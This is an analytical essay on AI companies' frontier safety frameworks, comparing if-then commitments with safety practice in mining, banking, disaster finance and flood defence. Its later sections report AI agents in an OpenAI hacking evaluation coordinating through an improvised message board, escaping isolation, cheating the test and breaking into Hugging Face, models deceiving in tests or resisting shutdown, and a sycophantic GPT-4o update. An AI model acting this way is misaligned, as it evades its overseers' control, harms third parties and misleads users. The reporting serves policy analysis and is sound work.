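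Such estimates may be very weak. Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and several answered above 1 percent, some as high as 5 percent. These were informal guesses, and a company could probably find other people who would give it a lower figure. Collman and colleagues reply that they want the figure published partly so that outsiders can dispute it. They suspect that commercial pressure discourages developers, including Anthropic, from making an honest estimate. A published guess would at least show what a company believed, but it would be a poor basis for deciding that a model was safe.

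Defenders mostly accept that the policies are inadequate. Paul Christiano, who helped refine the idea, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that even preliminary policies reduce risk by creating urgency about safeguards and making a pause more likely if the safeguards are late. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* judged Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies net-positive, though underspecified and not conservative enough. Anthropic's rule for precautionary activation allowed for some error in its tests. Collman and colleagues gave Anthropic credit for this caution, but the rule applies only to capabilities already on the list.

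Campos's later work suggests that he does not object to deciding in advance. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) recommend categories of expected harm with responses specified beforehand, because this forces companies to identify risks and plan for them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) combines thresholds with an explicit risk tolerance, an audit function and open-ended red-teaming meant to find risks that the initial modelling missed. A developer that followed it would have if-then commitments but would also have to keep looking for risks they do not cover. The calculative reading is therefore strongest against frameworks that contain only the commitments.

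### Too little calculation

Some of the complaints imply that the frameworks fall short of the calculative stage. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Only five of the companies had published a safety framework. The experts found that thresholds were rarely quantitative, and that independent oversight and the authority to enforce decisions were weak.

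| Company | Grade for safety frameworks | A fault named in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | Its thresholds are qualitative and not tied to levels of risk. |
| OpenAI | C+ | Its leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group. |
| Google DeepMind | C | It has no clear decision-making authority and no audit mechanism. |
| Meta | C- | It does not disclose its thresholds or give its board power over deployment. |
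| xAI | D | It has no defined decision-making authority or oversight body. |

Hudson's calculative companies already have much of what the reviewers found missing, including quantified risks. Aviation limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Ziosi and colleagues found nothing comparable in the frameworks, whose thresholds mostly describe scenarios in words. They could not tell whether the same tier represented the same level of risk for different hazards.

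A developer could correct every fault in the table and still be at the calculative stage, but the corrections would be worth making. Hudson, who was an expert witness in the Deepwater Horizon case, has seen what happens when a company does not apply its own system. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery, BP built what Hudson considered the best safety management system in the world at the time. In the Gulf of Mexico, BP introduced the system on its own installations first. A risk committee decided not to apply it to the well that Deepwater Horizon was drilling, because the rig belonged to another company. Hudson was prepared to argue in court that the system would have prevented the disaster. If he was right, fuller use of a calculative system would have saved the rig, which the workers' daily safety cards failed to do.

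One reviewer of the AI companies criticized an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and the lack of discussion of how companies chose their risks. More calculation would not resolve this complaint. Precise thresholds and independent audits would help a developer manage the hazards on its list more reliably, but they would not add hazards to the list unless the auditors also examined how the company had drawn it up.

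The grades are weak evidence about safety culture. The institute relied mainly on public documents and companies' survey answers, and it acknowledges that its method may undervalue culture because it is hard to measure. A low grade can show that a company has not published a threshold or given anyone the power to halt a release, but it reveals much less about whether staff actively look for safety problems.

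### What the law adds

Publishing a framework is becoming a legal duty. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose similar duties. In the European Union, developers can sign a Code of Practice as a way to meet their obligations under the AI Act. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, notes that new legislation increasingly treats such frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable.

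The Future of Life Institute observed that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these still had "weak teeth". This pattern fits paper compliance, although the timing alone does not prove that the law caused it. A company that must follow its own framework also has a reason to write a vague one, because a precise promise is easier to break. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns more broadly that AI risk management, on its present path, will multiply technocratic practices that suit the workflows and experts of large technology companies without reducing harm enough.

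Companies may also leave too much to the law. The index found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published no frameworks, and it called deferring entirely to government guidance on existential safety "complete passivity".

Hudson told the Safe Work Australia seminar that a disaster or a threatening regulator can push a company into the first big step towards improvement, which is getting organised. The next step, getting ahead of events, is much harder and comes partly from the company's own realisation that it could do better. Legal pressure can even work against this. Hudson has seen fear of litigation lead people to say, "Don't tell me. I don't want to know." He thinks they misunderstand the courts, because evidence of having tried hard to prevent an accident is probably a company's best defence. An AI developer's lawyers might still prefer that nobody test for a danger the law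 does not mention.

In a comment on Campos's post, one defender of codification agreed that the existing policies were insufficient but argued that enacting them would make better regulation easier to pass later. He expected several more opportunities to regulate as AI's economic importance grew. Campos doubted that there would be time, and wanted regulators to start from established risk management instead. The law does at least provide an outside check on whether a company keeps its promises, which no voluntary framework can guarantee.

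The European code also appears to ask for forecasts of future capabilities and a healthy risk culture, as well as lists and thresholds. Both would take a company beyond a purely calculative use of its framework if its staff took them seriously. A regulator can easily check that a forecast exists, but culture is harder to inspect. Hudson distrusts culture surveys because people know which answers to give. He would rather watch what they do, and he gives the example of an aircraft maintenance engineer working alone at three in the morning. A regulator could apply the same test to an AI developer by finding out what its staff did the last time a model produced a strange result that no threshold covered.

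## The view that use decides, tested on trigger plans in other fields

A third position holds that the same written rule can serve a calculative organisation or a proactive one, and that how people use the rule matters more than its form. Suppose two developers adopt identical frameworks, including the same threshold for biological weapons. Staff at the first run the tests on schedule, file the results and return to other work. Staff at the second start on the safeguards a year early, ask why a model scored as it did, and rewrite a test that has become too easy.

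Hudson's ladder supports this view because proactive organisations keep their calculative systems. The ladder also describes conduct, and a document that states a company's intentions is poor evidence of what its people do.

### How far to trust the ladder

Hudson's ladder is one of many maturity models, which sort organisations into levels of development. In *Maturity Models and Safety Culture*, Goncalves Filho and Waterson reviewed 41 publications on such models, 28 of which used levels derived from Westrum's types. Eighteen of the 41 reported no test of reliability (whether a model gives consistent results) or validity (whether it measures what its users think it measures). Only one reported on reliability and all four kinds of validity that the reviewers looked for. Most of the publications described building a model, and very few checked whether an existing one worked.

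Later research has not filled the gap. Curti, Gallo and colleagues, in *Safety culture maturity models in occupational safety and health*, found 17 further studies, 12 of which had developed a new model. Five of those 12 studies tested their model's reliability, and two validated theirs.

Goncalves Filho and Waterson also object that such models suggest steady progress, because people's beliefs about safety can weaken or relapse within a short time. They found few attempts to explain what moves an organisation from one level to the next. They quote the safety researcher Andrew Hale, who wrote in 2006 that little was known about whether companies could move up the levels at all. Hale also thought nobody had settled whether it would be enough for most companies to reach the calculative stage. The reviewers still think the models are useful for getting employees to discuss safety, and the discussion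 may matter more than the score.

These doubts give the third position only limited support. They are a good reason not to assign a developer to a stage based on its published framework. But anyone who calls a company proactive because its staff use their framework well is relying on the same poorly tested scale as a critic who calls it calculative. Observers can use Hudson's descriptions to decide what behaviour to look for, but the better evidence on whether that behaviour makes an organisation safer comes from studies that compare organisations using similar systems.

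### Similar numbers in different banks

Anette Mikes of Harvard Business School made one such comparison in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011). She studied two large banks, which she calls Fraser Bank and Goethebank, between 2001 and 2005 and conducted 75 interviews there. She conducted 53 more at five other financial institutions between 2006 and 2010. Fraser Bank and Goethebank both calculated "economic capital", an estimate of the loss that a bank has only a small chance, say 1 percent, of exceeding over a period such as a year.

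Fraser Bank used the figure to control its business. Managers allocated economic capital to each unit and judged the unit's profits, and its staff's pay, against the risk it had taken. People fought over the figure because it had these consequences. When the economic capital team proposed a method that would have charged more to the fastest-growing unit, that unit attacked the method and the motives of the team's head. The dispute lasted two years, and he and his team eventually left. His successor, who came from the unit that had won, produced a compromise that raised allocations for all divisions without changing any of them radically, and it passed unanimously.

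Goethebank's risk officers also calculated economic capital, but they treated it as a sign of whether risk was rising or falling. The three most senior officers met to discuss the most dangerous things that could happen and reported them to the board. In the insurance business, risk committees scheduled 15 to 30 minutes of their meetings for quantitative analysis and 45 to 90 minutes for special topics that nobody could quantify.

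Goethebank's scepticism had a downside, however. During the European insurance crisis of 2002, its economic capital team noticed that the risk in the insurance division's share portfolio was getting worse, but managers took corrective action only after the losses had shown up in the accounts. No rule obliged them to respond to the warning, and few trusted the number. A defender of if-then commitments could fairly cite this as a case for deciding in advance what a number will mean.

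At the bank Mikes calls Bank B, which relied heavily on measurement, the director of risk methodologies blamed the losses of the 2008 financial crisis on a "failure of creativity". He said nobody had been imaginative enough about what could go wrong, but also that it was not his job to propose cutting the risk. The chief credit officer of Bank E instead kept "mental markers", events he expected to see if a trend was developing. While he waited for them he adjusted his lending "quietly and little by little", and once three had occurred he pressed the bank's dealmakers to slow down. This amounts to a private if-then commitment with preparation built in, although nobody else could have held him to it.

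The study is good evidence that banks with similar metrics can use them in very different ways. It is weaker evidence about which use is safer, because Mikes did not compare the banks' losses systematically and much of her material is risk officers' own accounts of their judgment. The tools were also not identical, since Fraser used more advanced methods than Goethebank to measure operational risk. Mikes's phrase "calculative culture" refers to people's attitude to numbers, not to Hudson's stage. Bank C's chief risk officer was as keen on measurement as anyone at Fraser, yet every morning during the crisis he asked for a list of the nine largest positions. He accepted unchecked figures that might be wrong, because checked ones would have come months too late.

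### One safety system, five mines

Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair came closer to holding the written rule constant in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (2009), which covers 13 Australian mines belonging to two companies. They spent two days at each mine, held 151 interviews there with managers and workers, and interviewed 12 people from corporate management.

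Gunningham and Sinclair studied a company they call Minerals Inc, which had introduced the same safety standards, audits, reporting and database at all its mines about seven years earlier. They ranked five of the mines on injury figures and audit results over five years, giving more weight to recent years. On their scale, the worst mine performed twice as badly as the best.

Mistrust between workers and management was very high at the three lowest-ranked mines and much lower at the top two. Workers who distrusted their managers reported fewer incidents because they feared punishment, and they thought the procedures were there to protect management. Managers counted on the deputies, who supervise crews underground, to put the system into practice, but several deputies had been humiliated by a supervisor for making a safety decision that slowed production, and one resolved never to let it happen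 again. Some middle managers considered the system mere paperwork and let overdue safety actions pile up.

The second company, Coal Company, had left safety to its individual mines and was only starting to impose common standards. Its eight mines showed a similar spread. At one mine, workers had to complete a written safety analysis card at the start of each shift and before each new job. Workers commonly took a week's worth of cards home and filled them in beforehand. An auditor counting cards would have found full compliance, although nobody had examined the jobs described on them.

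At the better mines, managers investigated complaints promptly and told workers the outcome, even when they decided to do nothing. One manager had shut down his mine, at great expense, to fix a safety problem. Miners usually resent safety observation programmes, but one succeeded at another mine because an influential group of miners had helped to design it.

These findings support the third position, with some reservations. The companies helped select the mines to include both leaders and laggards, so a wide spread is unsurprising. Mistrust may also partly result from poor safety, since workers remembered accidents for decades and passed the stories on. The common system seems to have done some good. Minerals Inc's recordable incidents fell steadily after it adopted the standards, although Australian mining as a whole was also becoming safer. How the mines used the system explains much of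 the difference between them, but the findings don't show that they would have done as well without it.

Gunningham and Sinclair also warn against tighter checks as a remedy. Minerals Inc tried to secure compliance through audits, monitoring and discipline, and many middle managers responded by complying only superficially. If the same happened at an AI developer, tighter checks on its framework could improve its records while reducing candour.

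### Methane limits in Queensland

A safety system of this kind leaves people a good deal of discretion, more than a trigger action response plan does. Coal mines use these plans to specify what workers must do when a measurement, such as gas concentration, reaches each of several levels, so the plans are among the closest equivalents in heavy industry to an if-then commitment. They became standard in Queensland after an explosion at the Moura No. 2 mine killed 11 men in 1994.

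Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, studied that disaster. *Managing Major Hazards* (Hopkins, 2001) attributes it to organisational failure and argues that warning signs always precede such events. Hopkins later argued in *Risk-management and rule-compliance* that people making decisions close to a hazard need definite rules as well as an assessment of the risk. Someone who has to reassess the danger each time, under pressure to keep producing, can always find a reason to carry on. Karnofsky and METR rely on much the same reasoning when they ask developers to commit early.

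On 6 May 2020, methane exploded at Anglo American's Grosvenor mine in Queensland and severely burned five miners. Resources Review quoted the state's mines minister as saying the industry had not had such an event for more than 25 years. The rules adopted after Moura may partly explain that gap, but much else about mining changed over the same period.

Managers at Grosvenor had plenty of warning that methane was exceeding the permitted level. Mining Monthly's *Qld board of inquiry hearings into Grosvenor exceedances delayed* reports that 27 exceedances were under investigation. A hearing transcript of the Queensland Coal Mining Board of Inquiry lists 13 of them between July and November 2019, in the section of coal mined before the one that exploded. Inspectors had repeatedly discussed the problem with the mine's management.

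The inquiry found that the mine was producing coal faster than its drainage system could remove the gas, and that people there knew it. According to InQueensland's *Inquiry scathing of Grosvenor mine and 'unacceptable level of risk'* (2021), the equipment needed to drain the extra gas arrived a month after the explosion. Clayton Utz's *Queensland Coal Mining Board of Inquiry into Grosvenor coal mine explosion releases* lists a failure to take "timely and meaningful action" on methane among the main findings. The inquiry also found practical deficiencies in the gas monitoring, so better instruments would have been worth having, but people at the mine already had enough readings to know that the gas was out of control.

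Hopkins (2022), in *Submission to the Inquiry into Coal Mining Industry Safety*, explains how managers came to treat the exceedances as a nuisance. Before mining began, the company's head of technical services in Brisbane recommended drilling three horizontal holes to drain gas from a seam above the one to be mined. The mine's general manager agreed and put the holes in an action plan. The mine later reduced the number to two in a risk assessment. Short of time, it abandoned one partway through and never started the other. The head of technical services could advise and object but could not stop the work.

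The ventilation officer was in a similar position. Queensland law gave the officer safety duties but also put the role under the direction of the underground mine manager, whose superiors were pressing him for production. Grosvenor had five ventilation officers in the 19 months before the explosion. Experts from Brisbane audited the mine every six months and the parent company audited it every three years, but neither had any more success.

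Hopkins recommends that technical staff answer to their own chain of command, up to an executive who reports to the chief executive, and that bonuses depend partly on the number of exceedances. BP and Boeing reorganised their engineers along these lines after their own disasters. BP credits the change for its record since 2010, and Hopkins counts no major accident there in that time. This evidence is suggestive, but he chose his examples from companies that had suffered disasters, and he does not compare centralised with decentralised companies in general. His explanation also differs from Gunningham and Sinclair's. He would change who has authority over whom, whereas they found that orders from head office achieved little at mines where people did not trust their managers.

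At North Goonyella, another Queensland mine, the failures may have begun with the paperwork. After a fire there, inspectors raised doubts about how the mine had applied its trigger action response plans. International Coal News' *Inspectorate releases preliminary findings on North Goonyella fire* also reports that key staff did not appear to have reviewed or countersigned some important reports on ventilation, gas alarms and explosion controls, although the mine's own system required it.

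### Money before a flood, and after a drought

Relief agencies have usually raised money after a disaster. Under "anticipatory action", they agree beforehand which forecast will release funds, how much it will release, and what each agency will do with the money. The United Nations' emergency fund tried this in Bangladesh in July 2020. The agencies were to get ready when severe flooding was forecast on the Jamuna river about ten days ahead, and to act on a second forecast nearer the time. The fund provided about $5.2 million, and the World Food Programme sent 4,500 taka, roughly $53, to more than 23,000 households before the flood peaked.

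Ashley Pople and colleagues later compared households that had received the money with similar ones that had not. Recipients were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood, and they were still eating better three months later. The comparison shows that cash before a flood helps, but it is less informative about how much less the same cash would have helped a month later.

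The trigger in Malawi's drought insurance failed in the 2015–16 season. The government had bought the insurance from African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union. The insurer used a computer model to estimate from rainfall how many people a drought had affected, and paid out if the estimate was high enough. By the middle of 2016 Malawi had declared a national disaster and about 6.5 million people needed food aid, but the model estimated that only about 21,000 people were affected, so no payment was due.

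Investigators found that the model was based on a slow-growing maize, but many farmers had switched to varieties that ripen faster and need rain at different times. African Risk Capacity corrected the assumption and agreed in November to pay about $8 million. By then the hungry season was starting again, and the government had long since been forced to look for help elsewhere. The insurer deserves credit for admitting the error, but the policy was meant to provide money early and failed to do so.

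A flood a few days away is much easier to predict than a failed harvest, and the Bangladesh agencies faced a hazard they had seen many times, so the two cases do not show that flood forecasts make better triggers than drought models. Malawi's model failed because the people it described had changed their behavior. AI developers face a similar problem when attackers find new ways to use a model, or when users give it tools that test designers had not considered.

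### Flood defences on the Thames

The Environment Agency published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012 to protect London and the estuary from tidal flooding until the end of the century. Its planners did not know how fast the sea would rise, so they set out several possible sequences of works and postponed the choice between them. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and how often it has to close the Thames Barrier.

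Large flood defences take decades to plan and build, so the planners could not wait for an indicator to reach the level at which the existing defences would be inadequate. They estimated when that would happen and subtracted the time needed to plan and build new ones. If London may need a new barrier by 2070, and choosing, approving and building one takes 30 years, the decision is due in 2040. If the sea rises faster, the decision is due earlier.

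In its 2023 update, the agency brought forward the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the choice of a long-term replacement from 2050 to 2040. This is good evidence that people are using the indicators to change the plan. It is not yet clear whether they will find the money and do the work on time, and no flood has yet tested the result.

### What separated good use from bad

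At Grosvenor, people responsible for production could shrink a safety measure, and the experts who had asked for it could not restore it. In Malawi, officials also overrode the trigger's result, but they did so to release help that had been wrongly withheld. Whether discretion is a fault therefore depends on who has it and which way they can use it. A sensible arrangement would let many people call for more caution than the trigger requires, but only someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the product could allow less. Anthropic's version 2.2 did not fully meet this condition, because the chief executive shared the final decision and also answers for the company's commercial results.

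Grosvenor kept its production plan despite repeated warnings, whereas the Environment Agency moved its deadlines and African Risk Capacity corrected its model. But being willing to revise a plan does not guarantee using it well. A senior risk officer at one of the banks Mikes studied described "condition creep", in which a loan that was out of the question two years earlier becomes acceptable because business is good. Revising a trigger because evidence shows it was wrong is very different from revising it because it is burdensome to follow, and a changelog may not show which happened.

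Preparation made the clearest difference, because a trigger can fire on time and still achieve nothing if the response is not ready. The agencies in Bangladesh had settled the funding and the tasks before the river rose, and the Thames planners allowed for construction time when they set their dates. Grosvenor began mining without enough gas drainage and was still waiting for equipment when the gas exploded.

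A company can write much of this into its rules by naming the people who may override a threshold, requiring a review after a miss, and setting dates by which safeguards must be ready. So the strongest version of the third position, that form hardly matters, is wrong. A more modest version still holds, because the miners who filled in their cards at home satisfied a well-designed requirement without doing what it was for.

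### Three senses of "forward-looking"

Defenders and critics disagree partly because "forward-looking" can mean at least three things. In one sense, a rule is forward-looking if it concerns a situation that does not yet exist. Every if-then commitment is forward-looking in this sense by definition. So were the methane limits at Grosvenor, which is why being forward-looking in this sense is not evidence of a good safety culture.

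In another sense, a rule is forward-looking if it leads people to act before harm occurs. Bangladesh's plan did this in 2020. Malawi's insurance was meant to do the same but did not. Evidence about an AI developer would have to show when it began work on a safeguard, when the safeguard was ready, and when a model first needed it.

A rule may also be called forward-looking because it makes people search for dangers that nobody has listed. Hudson calls this proactive, and Hollnagel means roughly the same by anticipating. This sense is the hardest of the three to establish. The Bangladesh plan succeeded without such a search because everyone already knew that the Jamuna floods. In Malawi, people discovered the new maize only after the model had failed. Among the cases here, Goethebank's risk officers came closest, in meetings about whatever worried them most, which their economic capital figures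 did not require.

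## Does a list drawn up in advance cover the dangers that arrive?

Companies could promise in their frameworks to look for dangers that nobody has listed, but almost none has. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, where Campos works, scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" it. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

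Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 and a median of 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54. On finding risks outside the known categories, however, every company scored between 0 and 10 percent. Amazon and the technology group G42 indicated that red-teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA that it might test for "emerging risks", but none of them described a process for doing so. Meta held workshops with outside experts but scored no higher than the others. In 2023 OpenAI had promised to search continually for unknown risks, but in the 2025 version of its commitments, which the researchers scored, it promised to review its categories periodically or when it learned significant new information.

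Companies also gave few reasons for leaving out risks they knew about. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 percent for explaining their exclusions. Cohere left out radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating models, partly because it considered the research on them immature. Collman and colleagues' objection to leaving out poorly understood dangers also applies to Cohere's reasoning.

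The totals should be read with care because the criteria come from a framework that Campos himself had proposed, so a low total partly measures how far a company is from his idea of good practice. The researchers also read only the companies' frameworks, using the May 2025 version of Anthropic's. Anthropic had described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 and may still do it, but the researchers did not count practices that appear only in research papers. The scores for finding new risks are stronger evidence, because weighting the criteria differently would not raise them. They show that no company has committed to looking for new risks, although some may be doing so anyway.

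### How the lists have changed

Companies do revise their lists. The table sets the main changes since April 2025 beside what had happened by then.

| Date | Company | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Dropped persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a research list | Its recent models had already reached "medium" risk on persuasion. |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Began research on models that undermine their safeguards or replicate themselves | Fifteen months before its agents broke into Hugging Face |
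| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation | Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Added high-stakes sabotage; removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations | After models had used deception in tests |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Added a lower warning level for models that can evade basic oversight | Three months before the Hugging Face incident |
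| May 2026 | OpenAI | Covered manipulation and loss of control in a separate framework for legal duties | As its agents were starting to get around internal controls |

Most of the additions followed warning signs but preceded any catastrophe. By September 2025, some models had plotted and used deception in test scenarios, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind's update that month addressed models that might resist shutdown. Five months later, Anthropic added a category for high-stakes sabotage. The worry, according to GovAI, is that a model with extensive access to sensitive assets could manipulate the training or deployment of its successors. These additions come reasonably close to what Hudson calls proactive.

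The removals are harder to defend. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, and that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI continued to ban political manipulation and investigate misuse under other policies. But it would no longer specifically evaluate models for persuasive ability, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported, at a time when its models' persuasion scores had been rising.

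Google DeepMind started from a similar view but reached a different decision. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) notes that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, and concludes that manipulation alone does not justify costly security for model weights. The company still kept manipulation on the list, with a threshold it calls exploratory. This seems the better way to handle a danger of unknown size, because the company has to keep measuring it.

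The three companies also treat nuclear weapons differently. OpenAI moved them to its research list because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so a private company cannot fully study the risk. The risk therefore failed OpenAI's requirement that tracked risks be measurable, though the danger had not shrunk. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks without explanation, though GovAI suggests that the company may have come to think them unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind kept both. Because the weapons are the same for all three companies, at least some of these differences must come from how the companies choose hazards.

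Manipulation returned to OpenAI's published commitments partly because of the law. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI issued a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how its practices meet Californian and European requirements. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which it defines to include a model evading its developer's controls. Two days before its release, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs had reached the internet without permission.

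### A model that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, ten days after revising its list, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI published an account of the decision in early May. The update had done well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, mostly in its tone and style. Staff had discussed sycophancy before, but nobody specifically flagged it in this update, and the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases did not test for it. Managers had to decide whether to hold back an update with favourable figures because of a few people's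 unease. They released it, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

The testers' unease was a weak signal in EUROCONTROL's sense, and no rule required anyone to act on it. The fault may also have made the figures more favourable, because people may well prefer a model that agrees with them.

The Preparedness Framework would not have helped with the sycophantic update. Sycophancy was not a tracked category, and nobody expected the update to cause harm on the scale the framework requires. It would probably not have met the condition that harm be instantaneous or irremediable either, since flattery does its damage gradually and OpenAI could withdraw the model. OpenAI later promised to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the metrics looked good. Such a rule lets testers' unease count in the release decision without requiring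 anyone to predict the next fault.

### A break-in during a cybersecurity test

The next case concerns a danger that was on the list. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including a powerful one that it did not intend to release. It meant the agents to work separately in isolated environments, but they found ways to communicate, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes this largely to agents looking for ways to cheat on the test. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

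Cybersecurity was one of the three categories OpenAI tracked. The company had even made a very good forecast of a version of this danger in April 2025, when it warned that a capable, autonomous model might bypass sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run code. Such a model could then undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk.

The safeguards depended on how capable the model was and what OpenAI was doing with it. At the "High" level, the framework required protection against malicious users before external release. Before large-scale internal deployment, it required protection against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues harmful aims of its own. Security controls also applied during development. The full requirement for safeguards extended to development only at the "Critical" level, where it applied regardless of the company's release plans. OpenAI designated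 its first Critical model, Astra, on 1 September, more than a month after the incident (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

The framework did allow OpenAI to act earlier, by bringing a model under it during development if the company's forecasts suggested a severe risk. But this depended on an accurate forecast, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later said the company had underestimated what the model could do. A large evaluation with many agents was also arguably a large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI evidently did not protect it as one, because neither its safeguards for released products nor its monitors for models' written reasoning were running.

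Some of this exposure came from the way developers test for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, to find out what an attacker could get from it. This is sensible when the danger comes from a user, but when the model itself may misbehave, the test can create the situation that the threshold is meant to guard against, with some of the usual protections switched off. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's protections could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation more than a hundredfold. It also estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

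An April 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already pointed out that cyber was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities. Google DeepMind's framework of April 2026 has a similar gap. It requires protection against misuse only for external deployment. For models that may evade oversight, it also covers high-risk internal deployment, but not further development. A company following those rules could have had the same problem, unless it chose to treat its evaluations as high-risk deployments.

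In late May, one OpenAI team had already noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected system and the tests resumed, while the people in charge of the response either did not know about the message board or did not see its significance. OpenAI needed a rule about who had to be told of such behaviour and who could stop a run, which a longer list of hazards would not have provided. It has since promised clearer rules on both.

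OpenAI extended its rules after the break-in. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) made monitoring compulsory for training and evaluations in which the company's more capable models use tools. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. By late September it wanted structured safety documentation before any frontier training run of this kind continued, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the framework that would codify this was unfinished. The hazard was therefore on the list before the break-in, but the rules for the stage of development at which it appeared came afterwards.

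### Can other processes handle the rest?

Defenders can reply that developers reserve the frameworks for a few catastrophic risks so that those get enough attention, and handle lesser harms in other ways. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both describe their frameworks as one part of a wider set of safety practices. A framework that also covered sycophancy, fraud and hundreds of other smaller concerns might draw attention away from the threat of a biological weapon.

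The GPT-4o case partly supports this reply. The harm was real but well below the level of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could reverse the release within days, so this was not the kind of danger for which Karnofsky recommends advance commitments. But the other process was the one that failed. Its testers noticed the problem, and its managers gave more weight to the numbers. A company that answers criticism of a narrow list by pointing to its other processes therefore has to show that those processes can stop a release.

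The reply is much less convincing for the July incident. The damage fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the agents had got around the controls the company relied on to contain more dangerous models. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Nobody could pass it to another department as an ordinary product fault.

Defenders also point out that companies revise their lists. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. In the latest, the company commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year and says it continues to assess whether other kinds of severe risk may arise. The changes in the table are evidence that revision adds real dangers to the lists, sometimes early. But a company can also remove a danger while it is growing. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over OpenAI's changes in April 2025, with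 some praising the clearer categories and the new attention to autonomous replication and others concerned. Whether a revision improves a list therefore depends on the reasons for each change, which Anthropic did not give when it removed nuclear risks.

### What people would have written in 2020

A proposal for "retroactive if-then commitments" offers a way to check whether revision has let standards slip. The check is to consider what a careful person in 2020 would have written down as a reason to stop, and whether it has since happened. The proposal's example is a model that appears deceptive or misaligned, or that pretends to share its developers' aims. According to the proposal, this has happened or nearly happened, and companies should pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are necessary and the companies have put them in place.

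The question is useful because people get used to dangers. An AI system that broke out of a test and attacked another company's computers would surely have been on many people's lists in 2020. When this happened, OpenAI stopped the evaluation and delayed some of its training, which is part of what such a commitment would have required, but it did not wait for outside researchers to agree that its new safeguards were enough.

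However, the test is weak evidence about lists. The commitment is hypothetical, so nobody had to follow it, and anyone who imagines one today already knows which dangers arrived. They can easily include deception and leave out the fears that came to nothing. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, partly because people might use it to produce misleading text on a large scale. It released the model later that year after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A list from 2020 might well have contained triggers that would now seem far too low, and companies that honoured all of them could have stopped for little benefit. It might also have omitted sycophancy, or agents with separate tasks organising themselves through a message board.

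A fairer version of the test would use lists that people actually wrote. OpenAI's April 2025 warning about models that bypass sandboxes passes, since the danger arrived within fifteen months. Persuasion is harder to judge. OpenAI's earlier framework ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, and its models had reached medium on persuasion when the company dropped the category. Under the old rule, any higher rating would have blocked a release. It is unclear whether a later model would have received one, because OpenAI stopped testing specifically for persuasion.

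## Do the triggers give warning in time?

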